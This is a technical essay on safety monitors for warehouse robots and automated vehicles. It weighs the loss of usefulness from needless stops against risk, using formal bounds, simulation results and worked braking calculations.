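The warehouse robot would stop for the loose packing film even with perfect brakes, exact models and unlimited computing time, because its scanner cannot reliably distinguish the film from a person's leg. Wan and colleagues proved a lower limit on what a monitor with such ambiguous sensing has to give up.

Their theorem compares two situations. Driving on is acceptable if a sheet of film hangs in the aisle, but not if a leg is in the same place. The risk $\bar\alpha$ is an upper limit on the probability that the monitor permits an unacceptable action when the leg is there. The loss of usefulness $\beta$ is the probability that the monitor prevents the robot from driving on when there is only film.

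The third quantity is the distinguishability $\delta$, or total variation distance. It measures how much the distribution of the monitor's readings differs between the two situations. It is 0 if film and legs produce the same distribution and 1 if their readings never overlap. At $\delta = 0.2$, an ideal guesser who saw equal numbers of both would be right 60 per cent of the time.

The theorem states that

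$$\bar\alpha + \beta + \delta \ge 1 .$$

To prove this, start with the case where the leg is there, in which the monitor may permit driving on with probability at most $\bar\alpha$. Its decision depends only on its readings and possibly internal randomness, so replacing the leg with film can raise that probability by at most $\delta$. With film in the aisle, the monitor therefore permits driving on with probability at most $\bar\alpha + \delta$ and refuses with probability at least $1 - \bar\alpha - \delta$.

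For a risk of 0.001 and a distinguishability of 0.2, this gives $\beta \ge 0.799$. The monitor must block at least 79.9 per cent of the robot's attempts to drive on when only film is in the way.

Tuning the monitor hardly helps. If engineers accepted ten times the risk, the refusal rate would fall only to 79.0 per cent, because each percentage point of usefulness gained adds a percentage point of risk. To refuse no more than one time in twenty at the original risk, the monitor would need a distinguishability of at least 0.949, which would require a much better sensor.

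Taking more scans helps up to a point. Wan and colleagues derive an upper limit on $\delta$ for a simple model of a sensor with independent random errors, and this limit grows with the square root of the number of readings. If the limit is 0.2 for one scan, it is 0.4 for four, and the monitor must still refuse at least 59.9 per cent of the time. At 30 scans a second, the three extra scans take a tenth of a second, in which a robot moving at 1.5 metres per second travels 15 centimetres. If film and legs reflect the laser identically, no number of scans will distinguish them.

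There are two ways to operate safely without telling the situations apart. Engineers can rule out the dangerous one in advance, for example by fencing people out of the aisle, or the monitor can permit an action that is acceptable in both, such as creeping forward slowly enough to stop before contact. The safety logic in Negri's baseline design cannot do the second because its only responses are normal operation and emergency stop.

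Otherwise, the monitor needs better information. Wan and colleagues show that a more precise estimate of the robot's state never reduces the set of actions the monitor can certify, and may enlarge it. This information often exists already, but only outside the safety-critical path. Trapp's examples for a car are AI and data from other vehicles and cloud services.

The bound covers a single decision between two particular situations. The total loss from refusals over a working day depends on how often film hangs in the aisles.

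### Why some of the excess is worth keeping

Margins that look unnecessary in normal operation can prevent an accident when something unexpected happens. In one of Negri's hazard scenarios, 15 people and eight robots share a scene and the total delay rises to 116 milliseconds, although 95 per cent of stop commands should arrive within 100. Every component meets its own specification, and the limit is broken only because of how they interact. In another scenario, 50 robots operate in a system designed for 20, and the delay rises from 22 to 180 milliseconds. Such hazards are easy to overlook when engineers examine each part separately. Negri identified them by analysis and did not measure them on a warehouse floor.

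At 2.0 metres per second, a field calculated for a delay of 22 milliseconds would be 19 centimetres too short in the first scenario. A field calculated for 150 milliseconds, the longest delay that Negri allows, would be long enough, so the first scenario would require an allowance that is unnecessary at most stops. In the second scenario, even the 150-millisecond field would be six centimetres too short, unless another cautious assumption, such as a low deceleration, made up the difference.

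Wan and colleagues describe a similar problem in estimating the robot's state. If the monitor estimates 13 independent quantities and gives each a range that contains the true value 95 per cent of the time, all 13 ranges are right at once only 51 per cent of the time. To be 95 per cent sure of all of them, whether or not their errors are related, engineers would have to widen each range from 1.96 to 2.89 standard deviations on either side of the estimate.

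This is consistent with the argument about multiplied worst cases, because four quantities are hardly ever all bad at once, while at least one of 13 often is. Which calculation applies depends on whether a single bad value is enough to cause harm. A quick response can make up for weak brakes, so adding all the worst values together overstates the stopping distance. But if the monitor has put the person in the wrong aisle, that error alone can cause harm, even with good brakes.

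Limits can also be too loose. In a simulation by Berrueta and colleagues, a small drone had to fly past an obstacle whose radius in any direction was between 0.66 and 0.80 metres. The group set the radius to 0.30 metres in one barrier filter, and the drone crashed in all 20 trials. A second filter, which used a backup controller and was designed for the largest possible obstacle, prevented every crash. The comparison is weak evidence about which type of filter is better, since only the first was given the wrong obstacle size. But it shows that a filter with a sound method offers no protection if the assumption behind its limit is too optimistic.

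Wide, fixed limits are also easier to prove. If a limit depends on the situation, engineers must also show that the monitor will recognise the situation correctly. The Fraunhofer article argues for adaptive limits but concedes that the more deeply a system reasons about its own safety requirements, the less likely engineers are to be able to assure it. Rueß and Burton add that nobody can fully specify an open environment, and that its conditions may drift after the design is finished. In one of Negri's scenarios, the laser scanner's signal slowly deteriorates without triggering an alarm. A margin may cover such a fault even if nobody foresaw it.

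The safety margin should be explicit, not hidden in a comfort setting. In Trapp's example, the comfortable braking distance happens to protect people on a wet road, but an engineer who later raises the assumed deceleration to let the car drive closer may remove that protection without noticing. If the calculation used the braking the car can reliably achieve and listed the reserve for unknown faults separately, engineers could see how much reserve they had and check it against each new fault they found.

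## How much performance do tight envelopes cost?

A reserve against unforeseen faults is acceptable only if the robot can still do its job. An envelope may make part of that job impossible, which engineers can find out from a model before they build anything. More often, the robot can still do every task but is slower or less reliable, and engineers have to measure the loss over many runs.

### Can the robot still reach the states it needs?

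Researchers at LAAS-CNRS, a French laboratory, developed the Safety Monitoring Framework (SMOF) to find monitoring rules that keep people safe and still let the robot work. *Safety Monitoring for Autonomous Systems* (Masson, 2019) explains how the method works and where it fails.

Engineers start with a hazard analysis and turn each hazard into a condition that the robot must always meet, such as a speed below $v_{\max}$. They then set a margin below the limit, wide enough for the robot to brake in time even in the worst case. This divides the robot's states into safe states, warning states inside the margin, and catastrophic states. They also list the monitor's possible interventions, what each one does, and when it works. Braking, for example, is only sure to work if the robot has just entered the margin. Finally, a program tries different interventions for the warning states, and a model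 checker, like the one Benjumea and colleagues used on their rover, tests whether they keep the robot out of the catastrophic states.

A monitor that never releases the brakes would pass this test. SMOF therefore also requires permissiveness, which in its standard form is

$$AG\,(EF\,s) \quad \text{for every state } s \text{ that is not catastrophic.}$$

$EF\,s$ means that some route leads the robot to $s$, and $AG$ means that this holds in every state the robot can reach. $EF\,s$ alone is weaker because it only requires a route to $s$ from the starting state, so the monitor may later stop the robot for good.

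Masson tried the method on a robot that the French company Sterela was developing to measure the brightness of runway lamps at night. The robot's sensor sticks out to one side and has to pass 15 to 20 centimetres above each lamp. The hazard analysis covered 1,623 ways a mission could deviate from the plan and produced ten serious hazards, four of which a monitor could address. One of the four was a collision with an obstacle such as a lamp. To prevent collisions, a monitor that could only stop the robot had to do so whenever anything came close, so the robot could not have measured any lamps.

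The engineers had to change the design, so they added a third laser scanner, which distinguishes tall obstacles from low ones, and an intervention that prevents the robot from steering any closer to the lamps. The monitor could then stop the robot for anything tall and merely restrict its steering beside a lamp. The program found these rules in a simplified model with a single obstacle. A more realistic model had 94 warning states instead of 16, which was too many for the program to handle. Masson therefore entered the rules by hand, and the model checker confirmed that they were safe and permissive.

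The standard requirement can also demand too much. One factory robot from Kuka has an arm mounted on a mobile platform. Above a certain speed, the arm must not extend beyond the platform. If the monitor can only brake, it keeps the platform below that speed even when the arm is folded. This need not affect the robot's work, because its cruising speed can be lower than the limit. SMOF still rejected the braking rule because the robot could no longer reach one harmless state, driving fast with the arm folded. It accepted only a monitor that could also lock the arm, and engineers would have had to build that lock to a high standard of reliability.

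Masson replaced the requirement with a list of what the robot needs to do for its job: drive at cruising speed, drive slowly or stop, extend the arm, and fold it. For each need $r$, the monitor must satisfy $AG\,(EF\,r)$. The program then found the rule that uses only the brakes and never interferes with the arm. It also found a solution for another hazard, tilting a gripped box too far, which it had not found under the old requirement.

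A third hazard on Masson's list had no such solution. The robot must not enter a prohibited zone, and the only intervention is a full stop, which leaves the robot near the edge, unable to move again. Masson had to weaken the requirement for movement to $EF\,r$, which means somebody has to come and move the robot away. The method did not prevent this loss of movement, but it let the engineers see exactly what they were giving up. *Realizability Is Not Enough* (2026) describes an audit with a similar purpose, which searches a robot's finished rules for states the robot can enter but not leave.

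### Counting collisions and lost runs

Permissiveness in this sense is a matter of yes or no. A robot that brakes at every rack and takes all day to cross the warehouse still satisfies the formula, as long as it can always get going again. To find out how large the loss is, one has to count, for example with the scores proposed by Guerin and colleagues. Besides the availability cost, these are the safety gain $SG$ and the residual hazard $RH$:

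$$SG = \int_{\mathcal{D}} p(x)\,\bigl(R^{S}_{(f,m)}(x) - R^{S}_{f}(x)\bigr)\,dx, \qquad RH = \int_{\mathcal{D}} p(x)\,\bigl(R^{S}_{f^*}(x) - R^{S}_{(f,m)}(x)\bigr)\,dx,$$

where $f^*$ stands for flawless perception. If we add the two, the terms for the monitored robot cancel, so the sum is always the hazard that existed without a monitor. Nothing ties the availability cost to this sum, which is why engineers have to report it separately.

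In an invented example, a robot makes 1,000 runs. Without a monitor, 20 runs end in a collision and 980 succeed. With the monitor, 2 end in a collision, the monitor stops 120, and 878 succeed. When the 120 stopped runs are repeated without the monitor, 18 end in a collision and 102 succeed. Each run scores 1 for safety if nothing collides and 1 for the mission if the robot finishes. Assuming flawless perception would have prevented every collision, the safety gain per 1,000 runs is $20 - 2 = 18$, the residual hazard is 2, and the availability cost is $980 - 878 = 102$.

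The table compares this monitor with two others. In each row, the number of needless stops equals the availability cost.

| Monitor | Collisions | Stops that prevented a collision | Needless stops | Completed runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 0 | 0 | 980 |
| The monitor in the example | 2 | 18 | 102 | 878 |
| A monitor with perfect judgement about when to stop, but the same blind spots | 2 | 18 | 0 | 980 |
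| Brakes always on | 0 | 20 | 980 | 0 |

In the example, the monitor cuts the collision rate from 2.0 to 0.2 per cent but raises the share of runs the robot fails to finish from 2.0 to 12.2 per cent. Judged by collisions alone, this monitor is as good as the one that never stops the robot needlessly, and a monitor that never let the robot move would be better than either.

The result also depends on what one counts. Guerin and colleagues simulated a car that had to brake for a pedestrian stepping out between parked cars. In 53 runs, they degraded the camera images with smoke, sun flare and ten other types of disturbance. A monitor triggered the emergency brake if the contrast was too low or the detected objects changed implausibly from one image to the next.

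The monitor removed about three quarters of the hazard (a safety gain of 0.187 and a residual hazard of 0.060) and reduced availability by only 0.065 when it was scored image by image on whether it recognised the pedestrian detector's errors. When it was scored on what happened to the car, it prevented half of the accidents but reduced availability by 80 per cent.

The two availability figures differ so much because a single alarm ended the run. A run lasted up to 220 images. If false alarms came independently in 6.5 per cent of images, half of all runs would end within about ten images. In practice, false alarms tend to cluster, which reduces the loss, but a low rate per image can still end a run early.

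### Losses measured in simulation

In *Dynamic and probabilistic safety zones for autonomous mobile robots operating near humans*, Saffre, Hildmann and colleagues (2024) simulated a robot fleet and counted how many trips it completed under different safety rules. The robots crossed a grid of 32 by 32 cells, and people walked across their path through a corridor that took up the middle half of the grid. Under the static rule, the robots moved at half speed throughout the corridor, even when it was empty. Under the dynamic rule, they moved at full speed but could not enter the three-by-three block of cells around any person.

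Under the static rule, with nobody in the corridor, a single robot completed an average of 15.8 trips in 1,000 time steps. A trip is about 41.5 cells long, so at full speed the robot would have completed about 24. The speed limit therefore reduced the number of trips by a third, even though there was nobody to protect.

The same calculation works for other speed limits. If a robot covers a share $f$ of its route at a reduced speed $v_s$ instead of its normal speed $v$, each trip takes longer by the factor

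$$1 - f + f\,\frac{v}{v_s} .$$

Driving half the route at half speed makes a trip take 1.5 times as long, as in the simulation. A tight limit can make trips much longer even if it seldom applies. If a warehouse robot that normally drives at 1.5 metres per second has to drive a tenth of its route at 0.5 metres per second, its trips take 20 per cent longer. The limit calculated earlier for one metre of clear floor and a person who may walk towards the robot was 0.16 metres per second. If that limit applies to the same tenth of the route, trips take 84 per cent longer than normal.

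The dynamic rule did much better than the static one when few people were about, but each additional person closed off more of the floor. Above about 25 people, the robots completed fewer trips than under the static rule. When Saffre and colleagues enlarged the zones to five by five cells, the dynamic rule fell behind at about nine people. If we ignore overlaps, the zones cover 225 of the corridor's 512 cells at both crossover points, so the dynamic rule allowed more trips only while the zones closed less than about 44 per cent of the corridor.

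These results assume that the robots always know exactly where everyone is. In another simulation, the system missed half of the updates on people's positions. Whenever it missed an update, it had to extend that person's zone to cover everywhere they might have gone. The number of trips fell sharply when there were many people in the corridor. Ignoring the least likely places made the zones smaller, but robots then sometimes came closer to a person than intended. Saffre and colleagues currently advise against ignoring those places because doing so protects people less well.

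Even with perfect information, the two rules protect people differently. A robot under the static rule may pass directly beside a person at half speed, whereas the dynamic rule keeps at least one cell between them. The trip counts measure how fast the robots work under each rule, but not how much performance is lost to reach a given level of safety.

Fraunhofer IKS's *Safety Architecture for AI Components in Production* describes an envelope that does restrain a learned component, although the robot is an arm, not a vehicle. In this project with Hitachi, a simulated arm learned by trial and error to move a workpiece to a goal while a person entered its workspace in different ways. The researchers ran 10,000 scenarios and recorded the share that ended safely (the safety rate) and the share in which the arm also completed its task (the success rate).

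Each protective measure in the envelope raised the safety rate, and combining them raised it further. But in some scenarios the envelope intervened when the arm would have finished safely by itself. Fraunhofer IKS considers the loss of productivity acceptable. Its summary gives no figures for the safety rate or the rate of unnecessary interventions, so a factory manager cannot tell whether "acceptable" means losing one workpiece in a thousand or one in ten.

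### Little is public about real warehouses

Hardly any public field data show how often protective stops interrupt warehouse robots or how much they reduce the number of deliveries. Developers do treat lost operating time as a problem. Negri lists it among the losses that the design must prevent and rates its severity as "moderate", below damage to equipment ("major") and injury to a worker ("critical"). But a warehouse operator cannot use this ranking to estimate how much time will be lost.

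According to *Chapter 2: Operational Safety* of an Omron manual for mobile robots, a robot making a protective stop brakes as hard as its settings allow, cuts the power to its motors and engages its brakes. On Omron's LD series, motor power returns automatically after two seconds, whereas after an emergency stop somebody has to press a button on the robot.

To estimate roughly how much time is lost, suppose a robot drives at 1.5 metres per second, brakes and accelerates at 1.0 metre per second squared, and stands still for two seconds at each stop. Compared with driving on, it loses 0.75 seconds while braking and another 0.75 while speeding up again, so each stop delays it by 3.5 seconds in total. Twenty such stops an hour would take up about 2 per cent of the robot's time.

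If somebody needs five minutes to come and restart the robot, one stop loses as much time as 86 short ones. The loss is larger when other robots have to stop too. *Safe Human Robot Navigation in Warehouse Scenario* (2025) notes that when a package falls or a machine breaks down, operators often shut down the robots while workers clear the obstacle. Negri allows up to 40 robots in a zone, so shutting down a full zone for five minutes would lose 200 minutes of robot time, as much as about 3,400 short stops.

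The five-minute figure is made up, and the estimate leaves out the queue that may form behind a stopped robot. Still, operators can't tell much about lost throughput from the number of protective stops alone. They would also have to record how long each stop lasted, how many robots it held up and whether the stopped robot finished its run.

### Is the envelope to blame?

A smaller envelope recovers lost time only if the envelope's size caused the loss. Suppose that in the invented example, 60 of the 102 needless stops happened because a person entered the protective field but would have walked past, and the other 42 because dust or packing film triggered the scanner. Better sensing could prevent the 42 stops without changing the field. A smaller field could prevent some of the 60, and probably a few of the 42 as well, because the scanner would react to less of the floor.

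Saffre and colleagues' robot lost a third of its trips in an empty corridor entirely because of the envelope's size. The slow zone covered floor where nobody was walking, and no sensor errors or fallback contributed to the loss. An envelope can also block a robot completely, for example when a narrow aisle leaves no room for a fixed margin of half a metre on each side.

An envelope need not reduce performance much if the robot's normal behaviour lies well inside it. *A Formal Safety Net for Waypoint Following in Ground Robots* (2019) tested a monitor much like that of Kopylov and colleagues. Its simple model and its proof both allowed for some deviation from the ideal path, and the vehicles' motion fitted the model well enough that the monitor remained usable in realistic simulations. However, the proof assumed that something else had already planned a collision-free path, so the monitor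 did not have to deal with people stepping into the aisle. The result also provides little evidence about a filter that overrides manoeuvres a network has learned.

Other needless stops happen because a sensor cannot tell objects apart, as with the packing film. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a car that should stop for a pedestrian but only slow down slightly for another moving vehicle. With only a simple laser signal, the monitor would have to stop the car for both.

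*Certified Control* (2021) argues that this is a general problem for cars, because a conventional monitor cannot at the same time be simple enough to verify, intervene only when necessary, and prevent harm in a wide range of conditions.

Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, developed a monitor that learns human-readable rules for when a car's perception is unreliable, such as in certain weather or lighting. On recorded driving data, it improved safety more than existing monitors did while maintaining availability. This is encouraging, but the test did not involve a warehouse robot. Because the monitor depends on training, engineers would also have to show that its rules hold in new conditions.

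The loss from each stop also depends on the fallback. The availability loss of 102 in the invented example assumes that a stopped robot never finishes its run. If the robot can instead continue after every stop, and the delay reduces the run's value by a tenth, the 120 stopped runs are worth as much as 108 completed ones. Adding the 878 uninterrupted runs gives 986, compared with 980 successful runs without a monitor. The monitor would stop the robot needlessly just as often, but it would slightly increase availability because collisions also end runs.

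In Guerin and colleagues' car simulation, the 80 per cent loss came from false alarms combined with a fallback that never let the car drive on. Changing the distance at which the car brakes for pedestrians would not have fixed either fault.

A poor fallback can reduce safety as well. Guerin and colleagues also tested a monitor for a drone that has to make an emergency landing. A network proposes landing sites from a camera image, and the monitor rejects those that appear to contain a road or a building. If no site is left, the drone stops its motors and comes down by parachute wherever it is. On 420 images, the monitor removed 80 per cent of the hazard when the researchers counted the unsafe sites it rejected, but only 34 per cent when they looked at where the drone would land. The second figure was lower because rejecting a good site sometimes left the drone with a worse one.

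## Can the monitor wait until the last safe moment?

The robot loses less time if the monitor triggers fewer stops, and engineers can make stops rarer by delaying each one until braking can only just prevent the harm. Many encounters that look dangerous from two metres away are no longer dangerous at one metre, because the picker has moved on or the robot has steered round the crate. Whether the monitor can wait that long depends on how the learned component uses the extra time and how accurately engineers can calculate the last safe moment.

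### The safety-player and the counter-player

The Safety-Counter-Player architecture of Trapp and colleagues separates safety from utility. The safety-player is the monitor. It is the last line of defence against harm and ignores comfort and efficiency. The counter-player optimises utility by trying to keep the vehicle out of situations where the safety-player would have to intervene. A faulty counter-player cannot stop the safety-player from braking, so the counter-player is not safety-critical, and engineers may build it from components that cannot be certified.

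Trapp compares the aim to the way people drive. A driver guesses what other road users intend, keeps an alternative ready in case the guess is wrong, and drives smoothly instead of always keeping the worst-case distance. A machine needs AI and outside data to do this, and the counter-player may use both.

The paper is about automated driving, and neither its abstract nor Trapp's slides report a test. The evidence for late intervention therefore comes from related designs and from calculation.

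In the warehouse, a counter-player with a camera could recognise the loose packing film from several metres away and steer round it if the aisle is wide enough, so the architecture helps the robot avoid needless stops. The counter-player could not drive through the film, because the safety-player still has only its scanner, is no better at telling film from a leg, and would still brake.

### How much room late braking leaves

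Suppose a robot drives at 1.0 metre per second towards a crate, with a response time of 0.3 seconds and a measurement allowance of 0.2 metres. If the monitor is also responsible for a gentle ride and brakes at 0.3 m/s², it must act at a distance of

$$0.3 + \frac{1.0^2}{2\times 0.3} + 0.2 = 2.17 \text{ m}.$$

If the monitor brakes at 1.0 m/s², it can wait until the crate is $0.3 + 0.5 + 0.2 = 1.00$ metre away. This gives the learned component another 1.17 metres, or 1.17 seconds at this speed, to slow down gently or steer round the crate. The gain is larger when the obstacle is a person who may walk towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second, because a gentle stop takes longer than a hard one and the person can cover more ground during it.

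| Obstacle | Monitor brakes at 0.3 m/s² (m) | Monitor brakes at 1.0 m/s² (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Standing still | 2.17 | 1.00 |
| Walking towards the robot | 7.98 | 3.08 |

Braking late removes only the part of these distances that was added for comfort. In the last row, 2.08 of the 3.08 metres are there because the person is assumed to keep walking, and a monitor that waits until the last moment still has to make some such assumption. The counter-player can shorten the required distance by slowing down early. At 0.6 metres per second it falls to 2 metres, so the robot can keep moving where a faster one would trigger a stop.

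### A warning that rises gradually

The counter-player needs a measure of how close it is to an intervention so that it can slow down early enough. The safety-player therefore outputs an alertness value between 0 and 1 instead of a yes or no, and the counter-player can change its strategy as the value rises.

Monitors often calculate such a number anyway. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) describes the monitor inside a safety filter as a function that outputs a single safety margin, and notes that researchers have paid relatively little attention to the design of the intervention. In Trapp's design, the untrusted part of the system also receives the number. This does not weaken the safety argument, because the counter-player can read the number but cannot change it.

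Trapp's slides give no formula for the alertness value. For the robot and the crate, one simple choice would be

$$A = \frac{D_{\text{gentle}} - d}{D_{\text{gentle}} - D_{\text{hard}}},$$

limited to the range from 0 to 1. Here $d$ is the distance to the crate, and $D_{\text{gentle}}$ and $D_{\text{hard}}$ are the distances at which a gentle and a hard-braking monitor would have to act at the current speed. At 1.0 metre per second, the value is 0 at 2.17 metres, 0.5 at 1.58 metres and 1 at 1.00 metre.

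A gradual value is useful even when the counter-player is already braking. Suppose it brakes at 0.3 m/s² and aims to stop exactly 20 centimetres from the crate. The safety-player would still intervene just before the end, when the robot has slowed to 0.26 m/s, because the distance the robot would travel during the safety-player's response time would use up the remaining margin. The alertness value would be 0.26 when braking begins, 0.51 at half speed and 1 at the moment of intervention. A counter-player that responded to the rise could brake slightly harder and stop 22 centimetres from the crate, just far enough to avoid the intervention. With only a yes-or-no value, it would have no warning before the safety-player braked.

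### Replanning before an override

The closest related work with test results also comes from automated driving. In *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026), the monitor and the learned component exchange information in both directions. Lui Sha, who introduced the original Simplex architecture, is a co-author.

When the learned planner proposes an unsafe action, the monitor first sends back the violated constraint, such as the position of an obstacle the planner has missed, and requests a new proposal. If the new proposal passes the monitor's check, the car follows it. Otherwise the monitor brakes. The proof that the resulting action is always safe requires only a reliable check and a safe fallback in every state, so it holds however good or bad the planner is.

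The group tested this in a driving simulator with a stationary obstacle that the planner's perception had missed. The car completed 29 of 39 runs. It succeeded when the planner began a lane change before the car reached the monitor's braking zone. In a second simulator, the driving network could not accept external constraints. It hit the obstacle in all ten runs without a monitor. With one, it stopped in front of the obstacle every time and never finished the route. The test rules exaggerate this difference, because they ended a run as soon as emergency braking had stopped the car.

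The proof treats replanning as instantaneous. If a warehouse robot moving at 1.0 metre per second takes 0.2 seconds to compute a new plan, it travels another 20 centimetres in that time, so the monitor would have to send the constraint at least 0.2 seconds before the last safe moment. A rising alertness value would give the planner this time.

Information also flows from the network to the monitor, which is riskier. The monitor uses the network's estimate of the lane boundaries to decide whether an obstacle is in the car's own lane. It brakes if the obstacle is in that lane, and only releases the accelerator if it is in the next one. With an obstacle close by in the next lane, the number of completed runs rose from one out of ten to seven out of ten, and there were no collisions.

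Bansal and colleagues argue that this is acceptable because a car that misjudges its lane is dangerous anyway, just as a car with broken brakes is. They also show what happens if the network misjudges the lane and misses the obstacle at the same time. Let $f_1$ be the probability that the lane error causes an accident directly, $f_2$ the probability that the missed obstacle causes one if the monitor doesn't react, and $f_3$ the probability that the lane error misleads the monitor. The accident probability is then $f_1$ with the original monitor and

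$$f_1 + f_2 f_3 (1 - f_1)$$

with the one that uses lane information. For illustrative values of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.5, it rises from 0.20 to 0.56, compared with 0.92 without any monitor.

The group excludes such double faults from its guarantee and treats the two functions as independent. But in the test, both outputs came from one network using the same camera and laser data, so glare or a gap in the training data could plausibly affect both. The warning sent to the planner carries no such risk, because the monitor still checks whatever the planner proposes in response. Both tests also assumed that obstacles do not move, but pickers in a warehouse do.

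### Certifying the way back

A monitor can act late only if the fallback still works from wherever the robot is by then. Some designs therefore derive the monitor's limits from the fallback. In their patent for self-driving vehicles, *Safety Architecture for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman, Wagner and colleagues (2021) object that in a simple controller-checker pair, the checker shuts the whole function down when the controller misbehaves. Their vehicle has a second channel that always keeps a safe manoeuvre ready. That channel also supplies a "permissive envelope", which sets upper and lower limits on acceleration, deceleration and rate of change in steering. The main channel may control the vehicle freely within those limits. If it leaves them, the vehicle carries out the second channel's manoeuvre.

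Berrueta and colleagues turn this idea into a mathematical guarantee. Under recoverability, engineers certify only a trusted recovery behaviour and the states from which it works. The deployed behaviour, which may be learned, runs unchanged until the monitor switches to the recovery behaviour.

The recovery behaviour has a reference trajectory, such as a cautious line through a bend. Engineers define a distance $L$ between the robot's state and this reference, which combines errors in position with errors in speed. The recovery tube contains every state with $L \le r$, where $r$ is the tube's radius. Before deployment, engineers have to show that every state in the tube is safe, that the motors and brakes can carry out the recovery commands there, and that recovery always reduces the distance at some minimum rate $\gamma$. If the monitor switches at time $\tau$, the distance then satisfies

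$$L(t) \le e^{-\gamma (t-\tau)}\, L(\tau).$$

A switch from anywhere in the tube therefore keeps the robot in the tube and brings it back towards the reference.

The rate $\gamma$ also shows how large an error the recovery can tolerate. At the edge of the tube, recovery reduces the distance at a rate of at least $\gamma r$. If gusts and model errors together push the robot outwards at a rate of no more than $\gamma r$, the robot stays inside. A simple test of whether the fallback would work does not give this margin.

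#### Choosing when to switch

The monitor predicts where the deployed behaviour will take the robot and finds the first moment at which it would leave the tube. Any switch before that moment is safe, so the monitor can choose the time on other grounds. It minimises

$$J(\tau) = V(\tau) + \bigl[V_{\text{rec}} - V_{\text{dep}}\bigr] + \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert u_{\text{rec}} - u_{\text{dep}}\rVert_R^2 ,$$

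where $V = L^2/2$. The first term favours a switch when the robot is close to the reference. The term in brackets compares the value of $V$ after a brief period of recovery with its value after the same period of the deployed behaviour, so it favours moments when recovery helps most. The last term penalises an abrupt change of command, with $R$ as the weight. A poor choice makes the handover rougher but not unsafe, as long as the robot is still in the tube.

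Predictions can be wrong, so the monitor also measures the robot's actual state and checks whether the robot could leave the tube before the next measurement. This check requires an upper bound on how sharply the deployed behaviour can change the robot's motion, but not a full model of the network. Engineers could probably derive the bound from the limits of the motors and the steering.

For a warehouse robot that only brakes in a straight line, recoverability adds little to the braking formula, which already gives the last safe moment. Recoverability is more useful when the fallback is a cautious way of driving, because the robot then keeps working after the monitor switches to the fallback.

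### The drone and the racing car

The drone simulation mentioned earlier also tested recoverability. The drone had to fly 12 metres past the obstacle. Its fast plan assumed a much smaller obstacle than the real one, while its recovery plan allowed for the largest possible size. Like the barrier filter with a backup, recoverability prevented every crash in the 20 trials.

| Method | Mean time to goal (s) | Mean path (m) | Smallest clearance (m) |
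|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier filter with a backup | 6.72 | 13.40 | 0.227 |
| Recoverability | 5.21 | 12.34 | 0.146 |

Recoverability was 22.5 per cent faster than the backup filter, which had the same fast and cautious behaviours but blended their commands instead of switching between them. With Recoverability, the drone also passed 8 centimetres closer to the obstacle.

This result is evidence for switching over blending, but only weak evidence that the fast plan helped. The drone always stayed inside the tube, within 8 centimetres of the cautious trajectory, so following the cautious plan from the start would probably have taken about the same time. In seven of the 20 trials, the drone reached the edge of the tube before the planned switch, and switching there still worked. The gusts were stronger than the proof covers, so the real margin was larger than the proven one, at least in these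 trials.

The second test used a full-size IndyNXT racing car on a wet road course in Indiana, at speeds of up to 20 metres per second. The deployed planner followed an aggressive line tuned for more grip than the rain allowed, and the recovery planner followed a conservative line. The monitor looked at the sideways error $e$, in metres from the conservative line, and its rate of change $\dot e$ in metres per second. The car was inside the tube as long as

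$$0.5\,e^2 + 1.5\,\dot e^{\,2} \le 1 .$$

It could be up to 1.41 metres from the line if it was not drifting, or drift at up to 0.82 metres per second if it was on the line. One metre from the line, it could drift at no more than 0.58 metres per second.

In 30 minutes of driving, the monitor switched to recovery eight times. Just before each switch, the sum of the two absolute errors was between 0.25 and 0.80, with a median of 0.38. Afterwards it was always below 0.09, with a median of 0.04. Between switches, the aggressive planner drove without correction.

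The monitor did not wait until the last safe moment. In the recovery the paper describes in detail, it forecast a violation 1.68 seconds ahead and switched after 0.75 seconds, 0.93 seconds before the predicted violation. Both errors peaked below 0.5, so the left-hand side of the tube condition stayed below 0.5, half the permitted value. The car needed some of this lead because a switch between planners takes about half a second. The cost function also favours an earlier switch if that improves the handover.

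This test on real hardware was demanding, but it included no comparison run without the monitor or with a different one. The aggressive planner was not a learned controller, although the theory allows one. The on-board computer approximated the exact calculations. The proof covers a single switch to recovery, and Berrueta and colleagues leave a certified return to the deployed behaviour for later work. Neither test involved a person who might step into the recovery path, as a picker could in a warehouse.

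### Hard stops, loads and followers

Late intervention leaves less distance for braking, so the vehicle has to brake harder. In *Safety with Agency*, Lidard and colleagues (2025) call a filter "last-resort" if it does nothing until the vehicle reaches the boundary of the safe set and then takes over completely. They work on assistance for human racing drivers, and Princeton University's *AI Co-Drivers Shouldn’t Drive You Off the Track* says that for these drivers such safety "can feel like a takeover". The filter Lidard and colleagues propose intervenes more smoothly because it changes the driver's steering and braking as little as possible while still enforcing safety.

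On a warehouse robot, the load limits how hard the safety-player may brake. A rigid stack of crates whose centre of mass is at half its height tips over when the deceleration exceeds

$$g\,\frac{w}{H},$$

where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity, $w$ the width of the stack in the direction of travel and $H$ its height. A stack 0.4 metres wide can be 3.9 metres high at a deceleration of 1.0 m/s², but only 2.0 metres high at 2.0 m/s². Loose crates may slide or sway well before that. This limit moves the last safe moment earlier whenever the robot is loaded.

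Whoever is behind the robot also has less time to react. Suppose a second robot follows at the same speed of 1.0 metre per second and responds within 0.3 seconds. If both robots brake at 0.3 m/s², a gap of 0.3 metres is enough, leaving out the measurement allowance. If the robot in front brakes at 1.0 m/s² and the follower still brakes gently, the gap must be

$$0.3 + \frac{1.0^2}{2\times 0.3} - \frac{1.0^2}{2\times 1.0} = 1.47 \text{ m}.$$

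If both robots can brake at 1.0 m/s², 0.3 metres is enough again. Robots with late monitors can follow each other closely as long as the follower can brake as hard as the leader. A person pushing a trolley close behind one of them may not be able to brake as hard, so engineers would have to include that person in the hazard analysis.

In Trapp's architecture, the counter-player should make most hard stops unnecessary by braking gently beforehand. This helps with everyday comfort, but the safety case can't rely on it because the counter-player may fail. Engineers have to assume that a hard stop can happen on any trip, and show that the load and the people behind the robot can cope with it.

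### Smaller margins for error

A late monitor also leaves less room for error. In the crate example, the gentle monitor acts at 2.17 metres, and the robot is still 1.87 metres from the crate when the brakes take hold. If the distance measurement is right, the robot avoids contact even if it brakes at only 0.27 m/s². With the late monitor, the robot has 0.70 metres left and must brake at 0.71 m/s² or more.

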